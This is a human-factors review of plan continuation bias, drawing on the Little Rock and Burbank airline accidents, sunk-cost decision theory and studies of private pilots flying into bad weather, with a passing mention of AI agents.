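# Plan Continuation Bias and Escalation of Commitment: Why Operators Press On with Failing Plans, and What Carries Over to AI Agents

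## What plan continuation bias is

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to carry on with the original plan when changed conditions call for a new one. Pilots call it get-there-itis or press-on-itis. Much of the research comes from aviation, where cockpit recorders and accident inquiries provide an unusually full record of what a crew knew and when. Similar behaviour occurs when climbers continue past their planned turnaround time, doctors hold on to a first diagnosis, and managers put more money into failing projects. How far one explanation covers all these cases is an open question, and it now extends to AI agents, meaning language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results.

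This report uses several flying terms. An approach is the last part of a flight, in which the aircraft lines up with the runway and descends towards it. In a go-around, the pilots break off the approach and climb away, to try again or go elsewhere. A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned one. Pilots who fly by looking out of the window follow visual flight rules (VFR), which set minimum limits on visibility and distance from cloud. Weather below those limits is called instrument meteorological conditions (IMC), and pilots must fly by instruments in it. Airliners normally fly on instrument flight plans whatever the weather, though the crew may finish by eye, in a visual approach. Airlines also want every approach to be stabilised, meaning that by a given height the aircraft is within set limits on speed, path and descent rate, with its flaps and landing gear correctly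 set.

### Little Rock, 1999

American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at about 22:40 on 1 June 1999, more than two hours late and with 145 people aboard. *Human Error or System Error* (Dismukes, 2009) lists the cues in the order the crew received them. At 22:54 the airline's dispatcher told the pilots that thunderstorms lay to the left and right but that Little Rock was clear, and suggested they hurry. From their radar, the pilots judged that the storm cells were about 15 miles from the airport and that they had time to land. This was normal, since airline crews routinely fly between storm cells, and hold or divert if they have to.

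At 23:39 the controller reported that the wind had shifted. Thirteen seconds later came a wind-shear alert, a warning of sharp differences in wind over a short distance, with separate readings for three points on the field. Dismukes counts nine pieces of information in that message, more than the seven or so that a person can hold in working memory. The pilots asked to switch to runway 4R, which lined up better with the new wind. The request was sensible, but the turn back towards 4R pointed their radar away from the airport, so for seven minutes they could not use it to follow the storm there.

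The crew tried to land ahead of the weather with a quick visual approach. At 23:44 they lost sight of the airport and asked for an instrument landing, in which radio beams guide the aircraft down. They also asked for a tight turn onto the approach, which left them less time. The new route took them deeper into the storm. At 23:47 the controller gave the wind as 30 knots from 350 degrees, gusting to 45. The first officer read it back as 45 knots from 030 degrees, and the controller did not catch the error. Runway 4R points to roughly 040 degrees, so a 45-knot gust from 350 blows across it at about 34 knots (45 × sin 50°), while the same gust from 030 does so at about 8. The actual crosswind was over the airline's limit, but the misheard one was well under it.

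Then the captain called for the landing gear, the sixth of ten items on the landing checklist. The first officer lowered it, but the crew did not finish the checklist and never armed the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings at touchdown and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. In the last few hundred feet the captain lost sight of the runway in heavy rain. He saw it again just above the decision height, where he would have had to go around if he still could not see it. An automatic warning sounded twice because the aircraft was sinking too fast. According to a 2006 account by Benjamin Berman and Dismukes for the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer thought about telling the captain to go around, but if he spoke, it was too softly for anyone to hear. The aircraft touched down at 23:50:20, slid off the runway and 24 seconds later hit a lighting structure at its far end. The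 captain and ten passengers died.

Along the way the pilots had discussed whether the wind was legal for landing. They never discussed giving up the approach.

American Airlines instead emphasized the missing spoilers. Its statement, printed in Breaking Travel News' *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, stressed a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that they were the single most important reason the aircraft could not stop in time. This is true, but the Board named two probable causes, and the other was the crew's failure to break off the approach once severe storms had moved in. The two are probably connected, since the pilots forgot the spoilers while rushing that approach.

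### Burbank, 2000

On 5 March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 was flying from Las Vegas to Burbank, California, with 142 people aboard. It was more than two hours late, but there was no storm to deal with. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Brief* (2002) traces the trouble to about seven minutes before landing, when a controller fitting the flight between two others told the pilots to keep their speed at 230 knots or more. Their target landing speed was 138 knots. At 18:08 the controller cleared them for a visual approach, which automatically lifted the speed instruction, but he did not say so. By then the aircraft was so high and so close that it would have to descend at an angle of about 7 degrees, compared with the typical 3 or so. The captain noticed a 20-knot tailwind on his display, but the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of it.

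Southwest required an aircraft to be "in the slot", meaning stabilised, at 1,000 feet. Flight 1455 passed that height more than 50 knots too fast, sinking at over three times the proper rate. From 18:10:24 until touchdown the ground-proximity warning sounded continuously, first "sink rate" and then "pull up". The captain asked for the last stage of flaps even though he knew it would not extend, because a limiter on the Boeing 737 blocks it above 158 knots. "It won't go, I know that," he said. "It's all right." The first officer pointed at his airspeed indicator without speaking. They landed at 182 knots, went through a blast fence and an airport wall at about 32 knots, and stopped on a city street near a petrol station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

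Afterwards the captain agreed that he had been outside company limits at 1,000 and 500 feet, and he could recite the rule that called for a go-around. He said he had become "fixated on the runway" and could not explain why he had not gone around. The first officer told investigators he had felt the approach was stabilised.

In its press release, the NTSB (2002) concluded that a go-around had been the only safe option. Its formal finding, as quoted in SKYbrary's *B733, Burbank CA USA, 2000*, also faulted the controller for putting the aircraft in that position. The press release adds that full braking from touchdown would probably have stopped the aircraft before the fence. Boeing's simulations, however, put the braking distance on a wet runway at about 4,700 feet, and the aircraft covered only 4,150 feet before it hit. By either estimate, the landing came close to succeeding.

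### What makes crews press on

*Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) divides a pilot's decision into two parts, assessing the situation and choosing what to do about it, and either part can go wrong. At Little Rock, the pilots quite possibly never realized that the storm had arrived. At Burbank, the captain knew he was outside the limits and landed anyway, although Berman and Dismukes also report him saying that he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast. Both cases count as plan continuation, so the term covers people who don't see that the plan has failed as well as people who see it and keep going.

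Both flights were among the 19 accidents that Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) reviewed for NASA in *The Limits of Expertise*. These were the major US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that the NTSB had attributed primarily to crew error. For each accident, the researchers asked why any airline crew in the same position, knowing only what the accident crew knew, might have been vulnerable to the same mistake. They did not claim to know why a particular captain took a particular action. Their principle of local rationality holds that a skilled person's action usually made sense to that person at the time, given the facts available and the limits on how much a person can take in. A later book of the same title has a chapter on each accident that goes through the crew's actions step by step.

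Plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation article attributes the bias to three factors acting together.

The organisation is one influence on pilots. Airlines want flights to be safe, punctual and cheap, and pilots absorb all three goals. If a company words its limits as strong suggestions, pilots may bend them. Usually no harm results, and each uneventful landing makes the next deviation feel safer. American had no explicit policy at the time requiring a go-around from an unstabilised approach. But Southwest had rules on this, and its captain knew them, so the wording of rules cannot be the whole explanation. According to the article, people also tend to risk a very unlikely disaster to avoid a certain but minor loss, such as the time and fuel a go-around takes.

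The second is how human cognition works, and the main idea here is expectation bias. Someone who expects one situation is less likely to notice cues that it is really another. The Little Rock pilots expected to arrive before the storm. The misread wind report fits this fairly well, since the first officer heard a wind in which they could land, but the first officer may simply have misheard. Expectation bias is narrower than plan continuation bias. It affects what people notice, and it can occur in someone who has no plan to protect. *Continuation Bias*, an article in SKYbrary's online aviation-safety encyclopaedia, classes continuation bias as a form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already favours. That suits Little Rock better than Burbank, where the captain had the contrary evidence in plain view.

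The last is the information, which is often incomplete and arrives in pieces. The crew of Flight 1420 would have had to piece together that the storm was over the airport from a string of wind reports, a radar picture they could not see for seven minutes, and the view through a wet windscreen. At Burbank the excess height and speed were obvious, but no airliner cockpit had a display that used them to predict where the aircraft would stop, so the captain had to estimate that in his head.

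Once a crew has pressed on for a while, its growing workload makes the plan harder to reconsider. Dismukes and his colleagues call this snowballing workload. Continuing a bad approach leaves the crew with more to do in less time. At Burbank, the aircraft was descending at 2,624 feet a minute, and every task came up faster than usual. Stress narrows attention and shrinks working memory. The pilots then drop whatever seems least urgent, often the checklist and monitoring each other's flying, and react to events one at a time. They no longer have the spare capacity to ask whether the approach will work, so they continue the original plan by default, which adds more work. The first officer of Flight 1420 later recalled "how fast and compressed everything seemed to happen". He and the captain had been awake for more than 16 hours.

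A Flight Safety Foundation task force, reporting in 1998 and 1999, found press-on-itis in 42 per cent of the accidents and incidents it reviewed. This roughly agrees with the earlier figure of nine of 19, or 47 per cent. But both figures come from flights that had already gone wrong, so it is hard to say how often pressing on ends in an accident.

### Where the 75 per cent figure comes from

A larger figure circulates more widely. *Did you know* (McDowell, 2019), a short item in a Minnesota flying newspaper, cites a 2016 handbook of aerospace physiology for the claim that about 75 per cent of the tactical decision errors behind accidents the NTSB investigated were plan continuation errors. The item does not identify the accidents. SKYbrary attributes the figure to a NASA review of 37 accidents. In a later report on another Southwest landing, the NTSB wrote that about 75 per cent of *accidents*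 resulted from plan continuation errors, which is a much stronger claim.

The figure originated with a NASA group, Martin, Davison and colleagues, in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (1998). This is a sister paper to Orasanu and Martin's, with nearly the same title. The group looked for patterns in a set of tactical decision errors that the NTSB had already identified, and found that about three quarters were decisions to continue with the original plan despite cues that suggested changing it. The errors came from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). Large US carriers had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB gave 75 of them a major investigation and cited the crew in 37 of those. It found 302 separate errors in the 37 accidents, but only 51 were tactical decision errors, from 25 accidents.

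Three quarters therefore means about 38 of the 51 tactical decision errors, or roughly 13 per cent of all the errors in the study. It cannot mean 75 per cent of accidents, because only 25 of the 37 accidents, or 68 per cent, involved a tactical decision error. The 37 were also a selected set of accidents.

The Board's own tallies are consistent with NASA's. Captains who were flying the aircraft made 26 tactical errors by failing to act, and 16 of those, spread over ten accidents, were failures to go around. But Orasanu and Martin concede in a note that there is no way of knowing how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances and landed without trouble. The 75 per cent therefore describes decision errors only in flights that crashed, and doesn't measure how dangerous it is to continue. Some researchers go much further and ask whether the "bias" is more than a label applied in hindsight.

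Plan continuation *bias* is a proposed reason why crews make plan continuation *errors*, and counting the errors does not show that the reason is right.

### When continuing is a mistake

Persistence is often correct, so we need a way to tell a bad decision to continue from a good one that turned out badly. The outcome isn't enough to distinguish them, because the same decision can end differently. Orasanu and Martin give the example of wind shear, where one aircraft may land safely and the next may not. They prefer to judge the decision process by whether the crew considered the readily available options, took account of the constraints and thought through the consequences. That is a reasonable test of the crew's conduct, but it doesn't establish which option was better.

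Decision theory supplies a standard for that. Take everything that could happen from now on if one continues, weight each outcome by its probability, and add up the values; call the total C. Do the same for stopping and call it S. Continue if C is greater than S. Money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover is a sunk cost, K, and it drops out, because one has paid it either way:

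(C − K) − (S − K) = C − S

Suppose a cargo flight has already used $6,000 of fuel and crew time. Landing as planned will cost another $2,000, and the delivery is worth $20,000. Diverting will cost $3,000, and the freight will arrive a day late and be worth $15,000, so S is $12,000. Because of the weather, there is some risk that the plane will run off the runway if it lands as planned, which would lose the delivery and cost $5 million.

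| | Continue | Divert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 1 in 10,000 | $17,498 | $12,000 | +$5,498 |
| Risk of 1 in 100 | −$32,200 | $12,000 | −$44,200 |
| Risk of 1 in 100, counting the $6,000 spent | −$38,200 | $6,000 | −$44,200 |
| Risk of 1 in 100, had $60,000 been spent | −$92,200 | −$48,000 | −$44,200 |

The money already spent changes the first two columns but never the last. The break-even risk here is about 1 in 840, and it falls to about 1 in 8,300 if an overrun costs $50 million.

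Pressing on at a 1 in 100 risk of an accident is a terrible decision, but a pilot who does it will still land safely 99 times in 100. Someone who judges the choice from experience will conclude that it is fine, because it usually turns out well.

The past can still legitimately matter to a decision, both as evidence about how things are likely to go and because it affects what remains to be paid. If a project has used $90,000 of a $100,000 budget, spending the last $10,000 may be worthwhile even if the result is worth only $50,000 and nobody would start the project today. This is not a sunk-cost fallacy, because the $10,000 has not yet been spent. People do make mistakes over sunk costs, and experiments on this go back decades, but the fact that someone continued after spending a lot does not by itself show that they made one.

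Stopping has its own risks, and sometimes they are high enough that carrying on is right. Dismukes points out that by the time Flight 1420 was near the ground, a go-around would have taken it through the middle of the same thunderstorm as the landing. The better time to give up had been several minutes earlier. When a plan goes wrong gradually, the better time to stop has often passed before the last decision, so that decision may be more reasonable than the ones that led to it.

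Waiting can also be worth its cost when information is about to arrive. In a variation of the cargo example, there is an even chance that the storm has reached the airport. The risk is 1 in 50 if it has and negligible if it has not. The average is still 1 in 100, so a crew that had to choose now should divert and take the $12,000. But if $500 of extra fuel lets the crew hold for a few minutes and find out for certain, they can land if the storm has not arrived and divert if it has, which raises the expected value to $14,500. This only works if the crew can still divert at the same cost after waiting. The Burbank captain gained information throughout his descent, but the descent also used up the attention he needed to act on it.

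Signals are noisy, too, and a crew that dropped its plan at every bad reading would rarely complete a flight. Suppose one plan in twenty is failing, and a certain warning sign appears in 80 per cent of failing plans and 20 per cent of sound ones. One warning raises the chance that the plan is failing from 5 per cent to about 17, which may well be too low to justify stopping. A second, independent warning raises it to about 46 per cent, and a third to about 77. Someone who mistakenly judges each warning against the original 5 per cent, as if it were the first, never puts the chance of failure above about 17 per cent and may dismiss every warning. The pilots at Little Rock may have made a similar error, since they dealt with each wind report as a separate problem and could, for the most part, find an answer to it.

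### How it differs from escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action after negative feedback. The usual example is a manager who approves a second budget for a product that lost money on its first. By the forward-looking standard, this is the same mistake as plan continuation, but the situations differ in ways that matter for the explanation.

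In escalation, someone sees a bad result, has time to think, often weeks or months, and decides at least once to commit something new. In plan continuation, an operator is in the middle of a task that takes minutes or hours when conditions change, and continuing requires no decision. The Little Rock crew did not weigh the approach and decide to continue it. Very often there has been no bad result yet, only signs that one is more likely, and the first unmistakable negative feedback may be the accident. The wish to justify an earlier choice could therefore explain the manager's behavior but explain little about a captain with 35 seconds left and an alarm sounding, while overloaded attention is a poor explanation for a board that has had a month to read the accounts.

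Some cases fall between plan continuation and escalation of commitment. One example, which SKYbrary lists under continuation bias, is an Embraer 145 that tried to land at Presque Isle, Maine, in March 2019, in weather at the legal minimum. The first approach failed. The crew tried again in similar conditions, continued below the minimum height without the runway in sight, and crash-landed beside it. The radio beam they were following was out of line with the runway. Another crew had recently reported the fault, but the report did not reach them in time. The descent below minimums was ordinary plan continuation. The second attempt is closer to escalation, because the crew was repeating something that had just failed, and that failure was the best evidence available that something was wrong.

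## Continued visual flight into worsening weather

Unlike the crews at Little Rock, Burbank and Presque Isle, many private pilots cannot fly on instruments. If they press on in worsening weather, they can lose control within minutes of entering cloud. Accident investigators call flying visually into such conditions "VFR into IMC" (visual flight rules into instrument meteorological conditions). The decision is simpler than an airline crew's because it is mostly whether to continue or turn back.

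### What happens in cloud

People tell which way up they are mainly by sight. The balance organs of the inner ear help, but they can miss gradual changes. With the horizon in view, a pilot corrects small rolls without thinking. In cloud, a gust may tip the aircraft into a slight turn that the pilot doesn't feel. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the speed builds. The pilot sees the speed rising and pulls back on the controls, which would slow the aircraft if its wings were level. In a bank, pulling back tightens the turn, so the nose drops further and the pilot pulls harder, in what pilots call a graveyard spiral.

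*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) measured how quickly pilots lose control when they can't see outside. Twenty pilots with no instrument experience flew a Beechcraft Bonanza with the artificial horizon and two other instruments covered, while coloured goggles and window panels hid the view. Nineteen went into a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up almost to a stall. They got into trouble after 178 seconds on average, with a range of 20 seconds to 8 minutes, and seven lasted little more than a minute.

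The US Department of Transportation pamphlet *178 Seconds to Live* presents the average as the time such a pilot can "expect to live", which overstates the finding. Bryan and his colleagues stopped the clock when the aircraft reached a dangerous attitude, and the instructor then recovered it. They had also made the test hard on purpose, using an aircraft that none of the pilots had flown solo and loading it as tail-heavy as the rules allowed. Their pilots had no instrument training, but US private pilots have had to take three hours of it since 1960, according to the magazine *Flying*. It is unclear how much longer those three hours would help a pilot keep control.

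### How many accidents

General aviation covers flying other than by airlines and the military. Wiegmann and Goh (2000) studied its accidents for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*. They reported that VFR flight into instrument meteorological conditions (IMC) made up 2.5 per cent of the more than 14,000 US general aviation accidents from 1990 to 1997, but about 11 per cent of the deaths. Of the VFR-into-IMC accidents, 75 per cent were fatal, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

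That is roughly 350 accidents in eight years, or 44 a year. The number has since fallen. In *Silver Linings, Silver Bullets, and Other Fictions*, the FAA counted 180 from 2014 to 2023, or 18 a year, though it may have defined the category slightly differently. More than 82 per cent of the 180 were fatal, and 268 people died. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) lists between 323 and 426 general aviation deaths a year from 2017 to 2024, so these accidents probably account for about 7 per cent of all general aviation deaths.

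The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) Air Safety Institute keeps a separate count for noncommercial aeroplanes. Its *Overall Accident Data* lists 19 accidents of this kind in 2019, then 11, 12, 10 and 10 from 2020 to 2023. Of those 62, 58 were fatal, including all 20 in 2022 and 2023. AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026) gives 23 weather accidents of all kinds in 2024, up from 15, with VFR into IMC still the most common type. Fatal weather accidents rose only from 13 to 14.

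Crashes from continued visual flight into worsening weather are less common than they were in the 1990s, but they are no easier to survive. Nobody counts the pilots who fly into cloud and get out without crashing.

### Where the decision can go wrong

Wiegmann and Goh used Jensen's 1995 model, which is more detailed than Orasanu and Martin's two-part model, to sort the rival explanations for VFR into IMC. The main steps in Jensen's model are noticing a change, working out what it means, judging the risk of each option, and choosing one.

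A pilot may misread the weather, which is an error in noticing or diagnosing the problem. Another may read it correctly but be overconfident about getting through, which is an error in judging risk. Wiegmann and Goh suggest that training may encourage this overconfidence, since instructors teach pilots to be confident in their control of the aircraft. A third pilot may know the weather is bad and the risk high, but carry on to get home, to avoid disappointing someone, or because turning back feels like a loss.

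These explanations can all be true of the same flight, but they predict different answers from the pilots who continue. If misreading the weather is the main cause, those pilots should describe it as better than it was. If overconfidence is the main cause, they should describe the weather accurately and rate their own skill highly. Motivated pilots could judge both the weather and their skill correctly, so motivation is the hardest cause to detect by asking pilots what they thought.

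### Why gradual change is hard to see

Suppose visibility falls steadily from 8 miles to 2 over half an hour. That is a fifth of a mile a minute, so if the pilot looks up once a minute, visibility never drops by more than a tenth between looks. To catch the change, the pilot has to compare the view with the legal limit, usually 3 miles, which requires knowing the distance to the farthest visible object. At 110 knots, a normal speed for a small Cessna, the plane covers 2 miles in about a minute.

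Pilots' earlier impressions also affect how they judge the weather. In a doctoral thesis from New Zealand, *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, Walmsley (2016) gave pilots written scenarios and found that they relied too heavily on the first information they received when judging the weather. In a second study, pilots also showed confirmation bias. If the forecast was good, both biases would make worsening weather look better than it is. But reading a scenario is easier than flying an aircraft, so the size of the effect in flight could be quite different.

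The ceiling, which is the height of the cloud base, and the visibility also affect pilots' estimates of one another. In the simulator study *Pilot Weather Assessment* (Coyne, Baldwin and Latorella, 2008), pilots tended to overestimate the ceiling when the visibility was good. Pilots could therefore fail to notice how low the cloud base has sunk while the air beneath it is still clear. Instrument-rated pilots, who are qualified to fly in cloud, estimated the ceiling no better than the others and the visibility worse.

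Pilots may judge the weather no better from a map than by looking out of the window. In a 2024 FAA-funded experiment, 24 general aviation pilots with between 156 and 40,000 flight hours saw maps of the weather at reporting stations and judged the weather at three places in between. One of the three was always the site of a real fatal accident. The pilots were rarely right, and showing them more stations did not reliably help, yet they were at least "fairly confident" in over 62 per cent of their judgments. The researchers had to assume what the weather had been at the accident sites, so the scoring there is less certain. But if pilots plan flights this way, some will set off expecting different weather from what they meet.

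### The Illinois simulator study

Wiegmann and Goh tested several of the explanations on the same pilots. They recruited 32 people without instrument ratings from the University of Illinois pilot training programme. Twelve had their licences and the rest were students. Each flew a simulated Cessna alone on an 85-mile trip lasting about an hour. For about the first 45 minutes, the visibility was 5 miles and the cloud base was 5,000 feet above sea level. They then fell to 2 miles and 1,500 feet, below the legal minimum. The ground in that part of Illinois is about 750 feet above sea level, so the cloud base was then about 750 feet above the ground.

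From then, the pilots had five minutes to flip a switch to signal that they were diverting. The researchers counted anyone still flying after that as having continued, then blanked the screen and asked for estimates of the weather. Of the 32 pilots, 22 (69 per cent) continued.

| | Continued (22) | Diverted (10) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of visibility | 1.41 miles | 0 miles | Yes |
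| Average overestimate of cloud height | 2,270 feet | 2,213 feet | No |
| Own skill and judgment (1 to 7, 4 is average) | 4.64 | 4.25 | Yes, barely |
| Willingness to take risks (1 to 7) | 3.85 | 3.35 | No |
| How often they take risks (1 to 7) | 2.94 | 3.50 | No |
| Estimated chance that weather is the cause of an accident | 34% | 50% | Yes |

The pilots who continued estimated the visibility at about 3.4 miles on average, which would have been legal, but it was actually 2 miles. Many of them may therefore have thought they were obeying the rules. The pilots who diverted estimated the visibility correctly on average, although they misjudged the cloud as badly as those who continued. Flying hours and licences did not distinguish the two groups.

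There is also some evidence of overconfidence. The pilots who continued thought pilot error caused 39 per cent of accidents in general, but put the chance at only 21 per cent for an accident of their own. Those who diverted gave nearly the same figure for both. Oddly, the pilots who continued said they took risks less often. Wiegmann and Goh suggest that they were choosing their risks more carefully, but pilots who do not recognise a risk when they take one would be expected to say the same.

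The researchers used visibility estimates, self-rated skill and frequency of risk-taking to classify pilots as continuing or not, and were correct for 87.1 per cent of them. Guessing that every pilot would continue would have been correct for 69 per cent. The researchers also chose the candidate factors because they differed between the pilots in this same group who continued and those who did not, and they did not test the formula on new pilots.

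A bigger problem is that the pilots estimated the visibility after making their decision. Those who continued had a reason to remember the view as better than it was, so part of the 1.41 miles could be a result of continuing rather than a cause. The weather also worsened at a single point late in the trip, so unlike other experiments, the study does not test gradual change or whether the pilots would have turned back if the weather had worsened sooner.

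The study is weakest on motivation. The pilots rated how much about a dozen personal and social considerations had affected their choice, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. But the pilots were alone in a simulator, with nobody waiting for the aircraft and no car parked at the destination. Wiegmann and Goh acknowledge that these pressures may not have been real enough to measure.

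### Passengers

Baron (2011), in *Pilot Weather Decision Making and the Influence of Passenger Pressure*, a dissertation at Clemson University, studied social pressure by putting a passenger in the simulator with the pilot. Pilots flew further into bad weather when the passenger urged them to continue, and less far when the passenger urged them to divert. Afterwards, they were largely unaware that the passenger had affected them.

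If pilots don't notice social pressure, a questionnaire will not detect its influence, so Wiegmann and Goh's result is weak evidence for or against an effect. The same limitation applies to earlier work by O'Hare and Smitheram, in which pilots rated their own interests above other people's opinions.

Passengers are also aboard more often in VFR-into-IMC accidents than in other general aviation accidents. This alone doesn't show that passengers cause these accidents, because a pilot with passengers is more likely to be going somewhere, while a pilot alone may be practising landings near home and can stop when the weather worsens. Baron's experiment is better evidence because the flight was the same and only the passenger's urging changed.

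### What would help

If misreading the weather is the main cause, pilots need to get better at judging it from the cockpit. Coyne and colleagues' findings suggest that ordinary instrument training does not teach this. Better briefings would help only some pilots, since more than a quarter of those in the accidents the FAA studied had a documented briefing or clearly understood the weather ahead.

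Weather training would do much less for pilots who go in knowingly. The FAA found some degree of intent in more than 40 per cent of the accidents it studied. The true share of deliberate cases is probably lower, because the FAA's test was that the pilot "knew, or should have known", and a pilot who should have known may have misread the sky. Some of these pilots also took off into weather that was already bad, which is a poor initial plan rather than plan continuation. For deliberate cases, it makes more sense to reduce the pressure to arrive, for instance by agreeing with passengers before take-off that the flight may turn back. Baron's results suggest that a cautious passenger could be quite useful.

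A demonstration may reduce overconfidence more than a lecture. Bryan and colleagues wrote that the first attempt to fly blind startled all 20 pilots, however experienced, and that all of them thought students should experience this before flying cross-country alone. They then taught the pilots a simple drill for slowing the aircraft, turning round and flying back out of the cloud. After a total of about two hours of simulated instrument flying, the pilots succeeded in 59 of 60 trials.

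The usual objection was that pilots who knew the drill would use it to fly *through* bad weather. Bryan and colleagues therefore added a test to show trainees that they still could not navigate in cloud. There is some support for the worry. In Baron's study, private pilots with instrument ratings continued further than either low-time visual pilots or experienced professionals. About 45 per cent of the pilots in the FAA's accident data had the rating, but this doesn't show whether it protected them, because we don't know how much of this flying such pilots do. The FAA considers the rating a net benefit but warns that it adds to the temptation to continue.

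Teaching pilots to reason better has had little success so far. *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Instrument Meteorological Conditions (IMC)* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2002) described the decision training of the time as largely common sense and intuition, and relatively ineffective. Walmsley tried a more specific method, encouraging 101 pilots to consider the alternative before making a judgment, but it mostly failed to reduce the biases he had found.

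An easier approach is to assume that pilots will misjudge the weather and leave a margin for error. The FAA recommends that pilots set personal minimums, stricter than the legal ones, before they fly. A pilot who overestimates visibility by 1.4 miles and turns back when it looks like 3 miles actually turns back at 1.6. With a personal minimum of 5 miles, the same pilot turns back at 3.6, which is still legal.

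## Distance flown and nearness to the destination

The pilots in the Illinois simulator met bad weather late in the trip, which may have affected their decisions. Accident researchers commonly suspect that pilots grow more willing to continue as they get closer to the destination, which is called the goal proximity effect. It differs from the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already put in.

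The two are hard to tell apart, because on a single route every extra mile flown is also one mile fewer to go. A researcher who moves the bad weather from early in a flight to late changes both at once. Separating them takes trips of different lengths, for example:

| Trip length | Flown so far | Left to fly | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 50 miles | 50 miles | 50% |
| 200 miles | 150 miles | 50 miles | 75% |
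| 200 miles | 50 miles | 150 miles | 25% |

If only nearness matters, pilots in the first two rows should be equally likely to press on, and more likely than those in the third. If only investment matters, pilots in the second row should be the most likely to press on, and those in the other two rows should be equally likely. Even this design would leave other explanations open, since a pilot who has flown 150 miles is also more tired, has less fuel and is relying on an older forecast.

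Nearness can also be a good reason to continue. At 100 knots, a pilot 10 miles from the destination is six minutes from landing, while going back 190 miles would take nearly two hours. If the weather is closing in on both sides, carrying on may be the safer choice.

### Accident and incident records

In *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather*, Batt and O'Hare (2005) sorted 491 reports held by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau by what the pilot did rather than by how the flight ended. In 280 cases the pilot flew visually into IMC. In 60 the pilot made a precautionary landing, which means landing early, perhaps in a field, while the pilot can still choose where. In the other 151 the pilot took some other action to avoid the weather.

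The groups differed in how much of the trip the pilot had completed, though Batt and O'Hare could work this out for only 191 flights. The groups did not differ significantly in the pilots' age, flying hours or type of licence, or in the planned length of the trip.

| | Flights | Past half-way | Median share of trip completed | Fifth of the trip with most cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFR into IMC | 123 | 66% | 61% | Last (28% of cases) |
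| Precautionary landing | 19 | 74% | 71% | Fourth (53%) |
| Other avoiding action | 49 | 45% | 40% | First (31%) |

Batt and O'Hare suggest that the mid-point of a flight can be a psychological turning point. Half-way has no fixed operational meaning, since it may be 5 miles from the departure airport or 500, and the number of cases did not vary significantly with the actual distance from departure. But a gradual rise in cases over the whole flight would also put most of them after half-way. Comparing the two halves cannot show whether there was a jump near the middle, which would be evidence for a turning point.

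They also conclude that the chance of flying into IMC rose to a maximum in the final fifth of the flight. They base this on the share of cases that happened there, which was 34 of 123, when an even spread would have put about 25 in each fifth. But that share could rise even if pilots were no more willing to continue. If one in ten pilots who meet bad weather continues into it at every stage of the trip, and bad weather is twice as common in the last fifth, that fifth will have twice as many cases as any other. Bad weather could well be more common there. Pilots choose when to take off, so the weather at departure is usually flyable, but the forecast for the destination may be hours old. They also have to descend at the end, which can bring them down to the cloud.

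Attributing the peak to psychology would require knowing how many flights met bad weather in each fifth, including those that turned back without a report, and where each pilot first met it. A pilot who finds low cloud at mile 100 and flies under it for 80 miles before entering it counts as a late case, although the decision to continue came early.

The pilots who avoided the weather offer a rough substitute for the missing counts. In the second fifth of the trip, 15 pilots flew into IMC and 10 took other avoiding action, so 60 per cent of these pilots flew into IMC. In the last fifth the numbers were 34 and 8, or 81 per cent. Goal proximity predicts this rise, but the numbers are small enough that it could be chance, and pilots may be less likely to report a diversion than a frightening flight into cloud.

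Batt and O'Hare suggest another reason why pilots might press on late in a flight, which doesn't assume that the destination itself attracts them. Early on, the alternative to continuing is usually to turn back, which takes time and money. Later it may be a precautionary landing, and about 29 per cent of those damaged the aircraft, compared with 17 per cent of the flights into IMC. Flying into IMC was far more dangerous to people, with about 12 per cent of the cases fatal, but a pilot who dwells on the likely damage may decide to carry on.

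Engine failures don't depend on how much the pilot wants to arrive, so they are a partial control for exposure. O'Hare and Owen (2002), in *Cross-Country VFR Accidents*, searched 1,308 New Zealand records from 1988 to 2000 and confirmed 77 crashes on trips of at least 25 nautical miles. Of these, 31 followed a sudden event outside the pilot's control, in most cases an engine failure, and 28 were related to weather. On average, the weather crashes happened 78 per cent of the way to the destination, compared with 60 per cent for crashes after sudden events and 47 per cent for crashes in which pilots lost control or hit something.

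The control accounts for time in the air but not for weather being worse near the end. The weather group also mixes different kinds of crash. Seven of the 28 involved things like turbulence and downdraughts, and these came latest, at 96 per cent on average. The 12 classic VFR-into-IMC crashes averaged 71 per cent, which is much closer to the average for the engine failures. O'Hare and Owen say their findings are consistent with both goal proximity and sunk cost, and that they do not know when the pilots first met bad weather.

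### Simulator experiments

A simulator lets researchers choose where bad weather begins, so every pilot has the same exposure. In *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002), pilots flew a simulated cross-country trip on which the weather fell below visual limits either early or late. Those who met the bad weather early flew into it for longer before diverting, and judged it to be better than the others did. The opposite would be expected if investment or nearness to the destination were the main influence. Less experienced pilots went further. The researchers concluded that pilots pressed on at least partly because they misread the weather, rather than because they became more willing to take risks.

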